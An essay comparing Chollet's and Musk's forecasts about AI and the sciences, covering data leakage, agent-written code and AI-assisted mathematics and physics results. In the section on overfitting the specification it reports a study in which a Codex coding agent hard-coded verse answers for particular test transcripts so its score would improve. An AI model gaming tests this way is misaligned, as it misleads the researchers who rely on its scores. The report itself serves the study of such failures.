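$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

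This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. A trial of a drug whose effect is a quarter of a standard deviation would need about 250 patients per group.

Early trials are often much smaller. With 20 patients in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the drug's effect. An encouraging result from a trial of that size is a reason to run a bigger one, but it is only weak evidence that AI designs better drugs.

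AI could still make trials cheaper by finding better molecules. A drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. But if doctors want to know how many patients are alive after five years, they have to wait five years. The change in medicine has therefore been greatest at the start of the process, in choosing what to test. (Medical imaging, including MRI, is an exception.)

### Archaeology

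Archaeology was Chollet's most provocative example, but archaeologists already relied on computing for one of their most basic questions, which is how old something is. Radiocarbon dating goes roughly as follows:

1. An excavator takes a piece of charcoal from a layer and records exactly where it was.
2. A laboratory measures how much carbon-14 remains. Living things take in this radioactive form of carbon, and it decays after they die.
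3. If $F$ is the fraction remaining, the age by convention is $-8033 \ln F$ years. A fraction of 0.737 gives about 2,450 years.
4. The atmosphere has not always contained the same amount of carbon-14, so a program compares the result with measurements on tree rings of known age. For this particular result they are little help, because material from any time between roughly 750 and 400 BC gives nearly the same reading.
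5. The program can narrow the range by combining several samples with the order of the layers. Charcoal from a lower layer should be older than charcoal from the layer above, which rules out many combinations of dates.

The last step depends on statistical computing, but also on the excavator. If a burrowing animal carried the charcoal down from a higher layer and nobody noticed, the program may well return a precise but wrong date. Archaeological dating has depended on computing in the way the forecast describes for many years, but the most important skill is still interpreting the layers in a trench.

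Researchers also use machine learning to restore damaged inscriptions. They hide some of the letters in intact texts and train a model to predict them. A historian can then enter a damaged text and get a list of possible restorations, each with a probability. A similar model, trained on inscriptions that historians have already dated, can estimate when and where a stone was carved. The model will reproduce any systematic errors in those dates, just as models in chemistry reproduce the faults of DFT.

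Testing such a model on hidden letters is quick and easy, but the results can make it look better than it is. Roman tombstones very often begin with the letters D M, short for a dedication to the spirits of the dead, and a model will restore those easily, as would any student of Latin. An unusual name, which might interest a historian far more, is much harder to predict from other inscriptions. In a real gap, there is usually no way to check the answer unless the missing piece of stone turns up.

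Archaeologists also use image-recognition models to look for sites in aerial photographs. Suppose a survey produces a million image tiles, 100 of which show an ancient structure. A model that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other tiles will return 90 tiles with structures and about 5,000 without. Archaeologists then have to examine about 5,100 tiles instead of a million. They still have to visit the likely places to find out whether a faint line is a wall or a farm track, and often dig to learn who built it.

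### Where the change goes deepest

The fields differ mainly in how much data a model can learn from and how quickly someone can check its answers.

| Task | Data for training | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Over 40 years of reconstructed weather | Wait a few days |
| Energy of a molecule | Over 100 million calculations | Run another quantum calculation |
| Shape of a protein | Decades of measured structures | Determine the structure in a laboratory |
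| New material | Known crystals and calculations | Make it and identify it, which can take months |
| New drug | Many molecules, far fewer trials | Test it on patients, often for years |
| Lost text of an inscription | The inscriptions that survive | Usually impossible |

The first three tasks have changed the most. Checking a protein structure is slow, but biologists had already collected enough structures to train the model and test it thoroughly. For materials and drugs, computing has transformed the search for candidates, but most of the work that follows remains. These differences don't follow the boundaries between the fields Chollet listed, since a chemist who calculates energies has more in common in this respect with a weather forecaster than with a chemist who makes crystals in a furnace.

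Fields with little data could catch up in two ways. Some can produce more data, as chemists did for OMol25, but this isn't possible for Roman inscriptions. The other way, which LeCun hopes researchers will take, is to train general models on data from many sources and then adjust them with the few measurements available for a particular experiment. AIFS already does this on a small scale, training on four decades of ERA5 data and then on a few years of recent analyses. Neither approach makes answers easier to check, so doctors would still have to wait for a trial to learn whether a promising new drug works.

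## Will scientists still need to know their own field, and to program?

Chollet wrote in his thread that domain expertise will remain important in each science, just as linguistics is important in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. This was a joke at the expense of experts, since by 2021 most people who built language software used hardly any linguistics. If chemistry goes the same way, experts in chemistry will matter less to the field than people who can train models.

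So far, scientists still need to know their own field, because many of the errors they make with machine learning are hard to catch without knowing both the science and the computing. But AI agents have begun to take over writing code, which is a large part of the skill that Chollet told scientists to learn.

### The linguists at IBM

Frederick Jelinek, who had run IBM's speech recognition group since 1972, said at a workshop in 1988, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." People in the field still quote the line.

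The full story is kinder to the linguists. As Jelinek recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. Its managers assumed that the group would need linguists and lent it three. At the time, most systems in a rival project, which the US defence research agency ARPA paid for, compared speech with stored templates and applied rules that people had written by hand. Jelinek thought the best system in that project was Dragon, the work of two graduate students, which used statistics instead. (He was hardly neutral, since IBM used the same kind of statistics and later hired both students.)

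IBM's program looked for the string of words $W$ that best explained the recorded sound $A$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

$P(A \mid W)$ is the probability of that sound if somebody says those words, and $P(W)$ is the probability that anybody would say them. "We have four offices" and "we have for offices" sound the same, so only $P(W)$ can separate them. The group expected to get $P(W)$ from English grammar. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did.

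Instead, they counted triples of words in IBM's internal correspondence. Suppose "we have" appears 2,000 times, followed by "four" ten times and by "for" twice. The program then gives "four" a probability of 0.5% and "for" 0.1%, so it ranks "four" higher without any rule about numbers or prepositions. A triple that never appeared in the correspondence would get a probability of zero, which would guarantee an error whenever somebody said it. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words.

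According to Jelinek, nobody fired the three linguists, who went back to their old department in about 1978. He had once wanted to become a linguist, and his group still believed that grammar would improve the program. In 1987 the group paid for a large collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure, but asked that ordinary native speakers do the marking instead of experts, because it wanted quantity more than quality.

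Neural networks took this further. LLMs write fluent English, although their developers generally don't build in any rules of grammar.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, thinks the same thing has happened throughout AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin". His examples include chess, where a program based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, and the board game Go about twenty years later. In both games, researchers had spent years trying to teach programs what good players know.

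Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation. During a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in more knowledge of the field. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after a decade, and a simple method that can use all of it will overtake a clever one that can't. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle work on both kinds of method, but says that time spent on one is taken from the other.

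Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, extends this to biology. He expects future drugs to come from pattern recognition in huge datasets. He says a generation of drugs that began this way, without an elegant hypothesis, is about to reach the market, but he doesn't name any. He also expects robots to run laboratories around the clock, which would give the models far more data.

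Albergotti may well be right about how people will find drugs, but that doesn't mean biologists will no longer need to know biology. In chess and Go, the rules determine who won, and a program can produce as many practice games as it needs by playing itself, but nobody can produce clinical trials that way. AlphaFold, the most successful example from biology, had a good deal of biological knowledge built into its design and training data.

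Sutton was also advising people who build AI. He wants programs that "can discover like we can", and thinks that building in what people have already discovered gets in the way. That is reasonable advice for designing a learning program, but a biologist wants the discovery itself, and she can't recognise a new one without knowing what her colleagues have already found.

### What language processing still takes from linguistics

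Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2024), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, concede most of the point of Chollet's joke. They write that linguistics is no longer central to building language software, and that many of today's systems might look much the same if their builders had known very little about how language works. But they argue that linguists still matter in choosing data, testing systems, handling languages with little recorded text, and explaining what the models do.

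Testing is the most relevant of these to other sciences. Opitz and colleagues cite a study in which professional translators ranked translation programs correctly and casual online workers did not. In another, most of the automatic scores that researchers use to grade translations dropped too little when a negation was reversed. A program could turn "the drug is not safe" into "the drug is safe" and lose very few marks, since nearly all the words are right.

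Some languages also break assumptions that English speakers make without noticing. Several languages of Canada express in one long word what English would put in a sentence. A speech recogniser with a fixed list of words will constantly encounter words that aren't on it. Adding more won't help much, so somebody has to realise that the word is the wrong unit.

The joke is therefore accurate about who builds the software, but much less accurate about who can tell whether it works. It also compares NLP, which is mostly engineering, with linguistics, which is a science. A translation program succeeds if it translates well, but linguists still want to know how children learn grammar or why languages change. Chemists would also have their own questions even if a model could predict solubility without their help.

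### Data leakage

**Data leakage** occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its performance look better than it is. It is one of the most common errors in scientific machine learning, and one of the hardest to detect.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans from 200 patients, five from each, and half of the patients have a certain disease. A programmer follows the usual procedure. He picks 800 scans at random to train a model and keeps 200 to test it. For any test scan, the chance that the same patient's other four scans also landed in the test set is about

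$$0.2^4 = 0.0016.$$

So more than 99% of the test scans come from patients who also have scans in the training set. A model that had learned to recognise patients by the shape of their ribs, and nothing about the disease, could score over 99%. On new patients it would be right half the time, by chance. The solution is to split the data by patient instead of by scan, with 160 patients for training and 40 for testing.

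If a set of 1,000 medical scans includes five from each patient, a programmer who doesn't know this will treat them as 1,000 separate cases, and a doctor who does know it may not realize that it matters.

Other kinds of leakage are even harder to spot without knowing the subject. A model may predict a disease from medical records that include the drug doctors prescribe for it. A doctor would notice the drug immediately, but a programmer could miss it among hundreds of columns, perhaps listed under a code number.

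In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The latest count on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields as of May 2024.

The total depends heavily on which reviews they found. One review of legal research supplied 156 of the 648 papers, nearly a quarter. Twenty of the listed reviews report both how many papers they examined and how many had errors. Together, they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This percentage can't be applied to science as a whole, because the list excludes reviews that found no errors. The error rates range from 18 of 122 papers in a review of brain imaging to all 15 in a review of research on family relations.

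Computing skill did not protect people from these errors. The list includes 22 of 30 papers in computer security and 11 of 58 in software engineering, whose authors could presumably program.

Kapoor and Narayanan looked most closely at political science, where researchers try to predict civil wars. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that they checked the code of 12 papers and found leakage in four. These were the only four that claimed machine learning was better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of a country's characteristics into a probability of war. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared.

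In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so information from the test cases leaked into the training data. Two others reused a dataset with a similar fault. The fourth used variables that were stand-ins for civil war itself. A careful programmer could have found the first three errors, but recognising a stand-in for war takes some knowledge of politics. The errors showed only in the code, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

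### When an agent writes the code

Chollet made the skill claim at a time when somebody in the laboratory had to write that code. An agent can now do it.

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026), an astronomer at the University of Washington, thinks the slowest part of a project may now be verifying code instead of writing it. An agent can produce thousands of lines in minutes, but making sure they are right can take days or weeks. He also describes a new kind of error. An agent changes a script in step 2 of an analysis after the scientist has checked it, and she doesn't know that the result in step 8, which depends on the old version, is now out of date.

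Software developers check their code with automated tests, small programs that run it on examples with known answers. If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may not check very much. Barnes recommends breaking the code on purpose. For example, if a line should keep only measurements above a threshold, the scientist or another agent changes "greater than" to "less than" and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they were probably not checking that line. Barnes has written a software package to support this way of working, so he has an interest in the problem, but the method is decades old.

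Few scientists seem to have been working this carefully in 2025. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) is based on accounts from researchers, mostly at US universities, who each described one occasion when they had used AI to help with code and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. The table gives the share of the 506 usable accounts that mentioned each kind of check. Some mentioned more than one.

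| How they checked the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Running the hospital's code would not reveal the leak, because the code runs without errors and its output would look excellent. Reading the code would help only someone who knew that each patient had five scans.

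These figures probably understate how much checking went on, since O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote down. Someone who thinks a plot looks wrong is using domain knowledge even if she doesn't mention it. The accounts come from July and August 2025, when 62% of the respondents mainly used ChatGPT and only seven named Claude Code, an agent. Today's tools make fewer obvious mistakes, but they also produce much more code to check.

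In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) found that less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. The best predictor of how productive people felt was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Inexperienced programmers and people who rarely tested or reviewed their code also felt more productive. Novices may gain the most from the help, or they may not notice what is going wrong. The survey can't settle which, because it measured how productive people felt rather than how productive they were.

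### Overfitting the specification

Chollet has warned that agent-written code will overfit its specification. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. An agent that keeps revising a program until it passes a set of tests is in much the same position, with the tests as the training examples and the program as the model.

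*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which this happened. The team wanted software for an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program had to take a rough computer transcript of a recitation and work out which verses it contained and where each one began and ended. The team had 258 transcripts with the right answers. It gave the task to two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three times each. Each time, the agent had up to an hour or 30 attempts to change its program, see the new error score and keep the change if the score fell.

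Lower scores were better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers that it had copied in as answers to particular transcripts, while Claude Code's contained none.

The team then ran the experiment again with better safeguards. It held back some transcripts for a final test and told the agents so, stopped showing them the right answers when they failed, and kept each run's files separate. The copying stopped, but because the team made several changes at once, nobody can say which of them stopped it. On the unseen transcripts, Codex still did better at identifying and dividing the verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, though it also accepted a recording that was not a recitation.

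Setting up this experiment properly required knowledge of both basic machine learning and the Quran. People had to know that a program should be tested on examples it hasn't seen. They also had to know that the formula that opens a recitation counts as a verse in the first chapter of the Quran but usually doesn't elsewhere, or the reference answers would have been wrong. Neither task required them to write the program.

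Agents can also leak data in the old-fashioned way, by combining the training and test data before processing them. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that two systems for writing machine-learning programs sometimes did this. It is common on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, where contestants only have to do well on one fixed test set. The evidence is a handful of examples from each system, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested automated research systems for certain forms of leakage and found none in one system, The AI Scientist v2.

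Outsiders often can't check the work of AI research agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed these agents and found that 83% come with published code, but only 38% come with the records needed to confirm that a particular run produced the reported result.

### Is specifying and checking still computing skill?

Chollet counted machine learning as part of CS proficiency, so knowing how to test a model mostly counts as computer science by his definition. A scientist who knows why she must split medical scans into training and test sets by patient, rather than by individual scan, has some of the skill he meant, even if she has never written a line of Python. His claim about programming has aged badly, if programming means writing the code oneself.

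It may be hard to learn to check code without learning to write it. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which programmers who used an AI assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they were not significantly faster either. If people learn to check code mainly by writing it, a student who has always used an agent may never become good at supervising one. She might still learn through exercises designed to teach that skill, as pilots train for engine failures even though they rarely experience them.

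### Chollet's forecast about programmers' jobs

In July 2026 Chollet forecast that demand for software engineers would rise, although agents were already writing much of their code. The reasoning behind such forecasts is that people want more software when it is cheaper. If agents cut the labour in a typical program to a quarter, the number of jobs will grow only if people want more than four times as many programs. This has happened with other products. In *The demise of software engineering jobs has been greatly exaggerated* (Meyersohn, 2026), the economist James Bessen points out that people consumed 100 times as much cotton cloth after machines made it cheap, and that textile employment grew for a long time as a result.

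Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Studies done before agents arrived found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding. Even if agents cut that time to zero and changed nothing else, a developer would finish projects only about 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. The rest of the job includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for whether it works.

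The figures so far partly support Chollet. Meyersohn reported in April 2026 that advertisements for software engineers on the jobs site Indeed had risen 11% in a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

Hiring has fallen much more for beginners. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* reports that large technology companies hired 11% fewer engineers than in 2019, but 65% fewer new graduates across all jobs. Companies seem to want people who can direct and check the work more than people who can do the routine parts. A biology student who learns only enough programming to do the routine parts would be learning the skill that has lost the most value.

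### The case that scientists can stop worrying about code

According to Mint's *If AI can code, why are Big Tech founders coding again?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that coding may eventually disappear as systems turn what people want directly into working software. His company sells such systems, but his argument is serious. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025), which is mostly a guide to avoiding the risks, says that AI tools already let researchers with little coding experience do complex analyses.

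The Quran experiment is also evidence for this view. On the unseen transcripts, the agents' programs all matched or beat the one that people had spent months building. The best program, which now runs in the app, made about a tenth as many errors. Both agents independently pointed out that one of the team's reference answers was probably wrong, and the team corrected it.

Checking is supposed to remain a job for people. But if agents become reliable at finding data leakage, testing their own tests and questioning the data, most scientists will need CS proficiency about as much as a radiologist needs to know how an MRI scanner's software works. Chollet's joke would then be wrong about who gets replaced. In language processing, programmers replaced linguists, but in a biology laboratory the agent would replace the programmer, and the biologist would still have to decide which questions were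 worth asking.

A scientist would still know things that aren't in the data. On a dig, for example, only the excavator may know that an animal burrowed through a trench.

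## How does the forecast differ from AI surpassing human researchers?

Chollet told scientists to learn computing because he assumed they would still be doing the research. Musk replied that AI would "beat all fields", which is a forecast about how good machines will be at research. The two forecasts differ on all four points in the table.

| | Chollet, 2021 | Musk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the research? | Scientists, with computers | AI |
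| What has to happen? | Computing becomes necessary | AI becomes better than people |
| What follows for scientists? | They should learn computing | Learning computing won't save them |
| When? | 2031 to 2041 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Musk offered scientists no advice, so his entry in the third row is only what would follow if he were right.

He called Chollet's timeline "conservative", but a date is conservative only compared with another date for the same event. Someone in 1900 might have forecast that most families would own a car within thirty years, and someone else might have called that conservative because cars would drive themselves by 1910. Whether or not the second forecast was right, it would be very little evidence about when families would buy cars.

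### What "beat all fields" leaves open

In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called an AI result on the equations of fluid flow a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", as Scientific American reported. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Both sides had agreed on the rules, and nobody doubted who the best human player was. But science has no agreed opponent or final score, so Musk's phrase could mean several things.

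The claim that AI will surpass human researchers can mean that it will beat the average scientist, the best scientist, or the whole profession combined. Take a science with 100 specialities and 100 researchers in each. An AI model that ranked ahead of 90% of the researchers in every speciality would be more versatile than any human has ever been, yet ten people in each speciality would still be better. Whether it had surpassed human researchers would depend on whether the measure was breadth or the best answer to a particular question. Beating the whole profession combined would be harder still, because the model would have to outdo 10,000 people who read and correct each other's work.

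Musk also didn't say which tasks he had in mind. Research includes choosing a question, designing and running an experiment, analysing the results and persuading others that they are right. In his earlier exchange with Guillermo Rauch, he limited his forecast to digital work. The Free Press Journal report on that exchange, which relied on a summary circulating on X, lists research and scientific modelling among the fields he named, along with accounting and customer support.

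If the same limit applies to his reply to Chollet, then "all fields" means the part of each field that is done on a computer, which is nearly all of number theory and perhaps half of chemistry. If the limit doesn't apply, the forecast is much less likely to come true, because robots would also have to become better than people at dissecting a mouse and excavating a burial within about two years.

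### Necessary or better

Neither forecast implies the other. It is easiest to show this with single tasks, since no whole field is uniform.

| | Scientists depend on computing | Scientists can work without it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it better** | Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence | Proving theorems in number theory |
| **People do it better** | Dating an archaeological site | Excavating a trench |

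Archaeologists need a program to turn radiocarbon measurements into dates, but nobody has shown that AI can interpret the layers of a site better than an experienced excavator. In number theory the position is reversed. Plenty of number theorists could still work with a pencil and a good library, as their predecessors did for centuries, although AI has now proved the theorem they wanted most. (It doesn't follow that AI is better at everything a number theorist does, such as teaching students or noticing a promising question.)

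The forecasts can also conflict. Chollet's skill claim suggests that scientists with CS proficiency will stay relevant, but an AI that outdid every researcher would also outdo those who can program. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, the first year of Chollet's forecast period and three years after Musk's latest date. If Musk is right, her programming skill will be of little use to her career.

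The dependence claim would be much more accurate, because research that AI carries out requires computing. On a charitable reading, Musk may have meant by "conservative" that AI will make every science computational by 2028, which would be an earlier date for something Chollet predicted. But if AI brought this about, Chollet's advice would be useless.

Scientists might keep their jobs even if AI were better at every part of them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one because her own time is scarce. This holds only as long as AI is scarce or expensive, and even then the work left to people need not involve programming. It would more likely be whatever work AI had the smallest advantage in, perhaps handling lab mice.

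### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has come furthest as a researcher in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers with real part ½. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, would limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

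Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

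Other people certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, confirmed that every step is valid.

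Nobody had to understand the proof to carry out these checks, and so far nobody fully does. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to pay Alpöge, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected a proof like this.

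The proof is better evidence that a good mathematician with Claude can beat all other mathematicians than that Claude could have done so alone, because a mathematician chose the problem and the approach. AI did surpass human researchers by the most obvious standard, since mathematicians had tried for 167 years and failed.

### An algorithm nobody asked for

People contributed much less to the discovery described in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and for decades theorists had failed to reduce the exponent. Many adopted the working assumption that nobody could, and used it to argue that other problems were hard too. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of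 points in a network, which took about $n^3$ steps.

An Anthropic employee had set an internal model to work on open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead it produced a faster algorithm for solving that problem. The session generated 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input.

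The algorithm multiplies two thin tables of numbers, one with $N$ rows and $D$ columns and the other with $D$ rows and $N$ columns, when only some of the $N^2$ entries in the answer are wanted. If $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ entries are wanted, calculating them one by one takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps, and calculating the entire answer by the best known method takes slightly more than $N^2$. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried the same kind of trick with other methods, without success.

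They then simplified, strengthened and extended the result. The exponent for 3SUM falls from 2 to 1.9992, and the exponent for shortest routes falls from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM improvement saves less than 2% of the steps. The saving is negligible in practice, but it matters a great deal for the theory that the exponent could fall at all.

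People had still done a lot of the work beforehand. The algorithm solves a problem about tables, and it applies to 3SUM only because theorists had spent years proving that 3SUM can be converted into problems of that kind. They did so to show that those problems were hard, but the same conversions now make 3SUM easier to solve.

Other results followed quickly. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that AI had helped to refute several of the field's central assumptions within weeks, including one that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted independently. People have also kept working on these problems. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the result to sums of any larger odd number of terms.

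In several of these cases, AI found the result and people made it intelligible. ChatGPT produced both proofs in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) after different suggestions from the human authors, who then checked the proofs and rewrote them because the originals were hard to follow. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the mathematician Terence Tao has told colleagues that journals and hiring committees should start to value the work of explaining results found by AI. Explaining results is not a computing skill, and it would give mathematicians useful work even if Musk turned out to be right about their field.

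The result that Buckmaster compared to Deep Blue also grew out of human ideas. It concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with a tiny part of the fluid speeding up without limit. Two teams announced AI-assisted answers within 12 hours of each other, and Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on an unusual strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

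### Choosing experiments

A computer can check a finished piece of mathematics, but most scientists have to decide which experiment to run next without knowing whether it will work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models make these decisions. They wrote eight research problems in AI, such as choosing training data for a language model, each with a score to maximise. A person or an AI model acted as the researcher, proposing experiments and interpreting the results, while the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran all the code. This let them compare models with people on judgement alone.

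They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. Everyone had 40 hours on one graphics processor. If an expert needed $C_{\text{expert}}$ hours to reach a certain score and the model needed $C_{\text{model}}$, the model's multiplier is

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, meaning it would typically take about 17 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in the full 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few problems and results varied enormously between them. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

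An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. At least in this kind of research, scientists can't count on AI being too expensive to replace them.

But it is a narrow kind of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and they say they did not measure one part of good judgement, deciding which problems are worth solving. Every attempt also came with a quick and reliable score, which a biologist almost never has. When they withheld the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance.

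The models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was more than random variation. The best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. About 92% of the human submissions used known recipes or combinations of known parts, and the remaining 8% modified a part.

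"Beating the best expert" here means beating the best of roughly three people per problem, who weren't allowed to use AI to plan their experiments. That restriction was sensible for measuring the models, but working scientists in 2026 don't have it, so the test doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 alone would beat a good scientist who uses it.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish its researchers' ordinary work tasks without help. Many of these tasks have no clear score.

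| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success varied widely by type of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

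OpenAI warns that part of the rise in the agents' success rate could come from changes in which tasks researchers give them. Researchers who learn what an agent does well will give it more of that work, so its success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same. The rate can also fall if researchers come to trust the agents more and give them harder work.

OpenAI also asked researchers where their ideas had come from. Those working on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would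 keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

These figures are well below what AI would need to surpass the researchers in a field. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known forecasts, which extrapolate from tests with clear right answers, greatly overestimate how long a task AI can manage in real research, and that the gap is growing. The OpenAI data support his claim about AI's present ability, but they give less support to his claim that the gap is growing, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

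OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, one that works under human supervision on deep learning and on making AI safe. For Musk's forecast to be right, AI would have to beat chemists, historians of Rome and everybody else at about the time one of the leading companies hopes to automate research in its own field. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, recently raised his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That still leaves about one chance in three that AI won't even have matched people by then.

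### Physics in November

In November 2026, two physicists published work they had done with GPT-6 Astra. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford wrote an 83-page paper on quantising gravity, which means describing it in the terms physicists use for the other forces. He used about 400 million tokens, roughly 25 times as many as the 3SUM session used. Nathaniel Craig proposed a way of putting the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, onto a grid of points in space and time. According to Inc. Russia, physicists had been trying to do this for more than 50 years, and Craig thinks his method needs more work before anyone can use it.

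It is much harder to say whether these papers surpass the work of human researchers. Lean can check the mathematics of a theory of gravity, but a theory with flawless mathematics can still fail to describe the universe. Chandrasekaran's theory reproduces a known correction to the entropy of black holes, which is a good sign, but no experiment has tested the theory.

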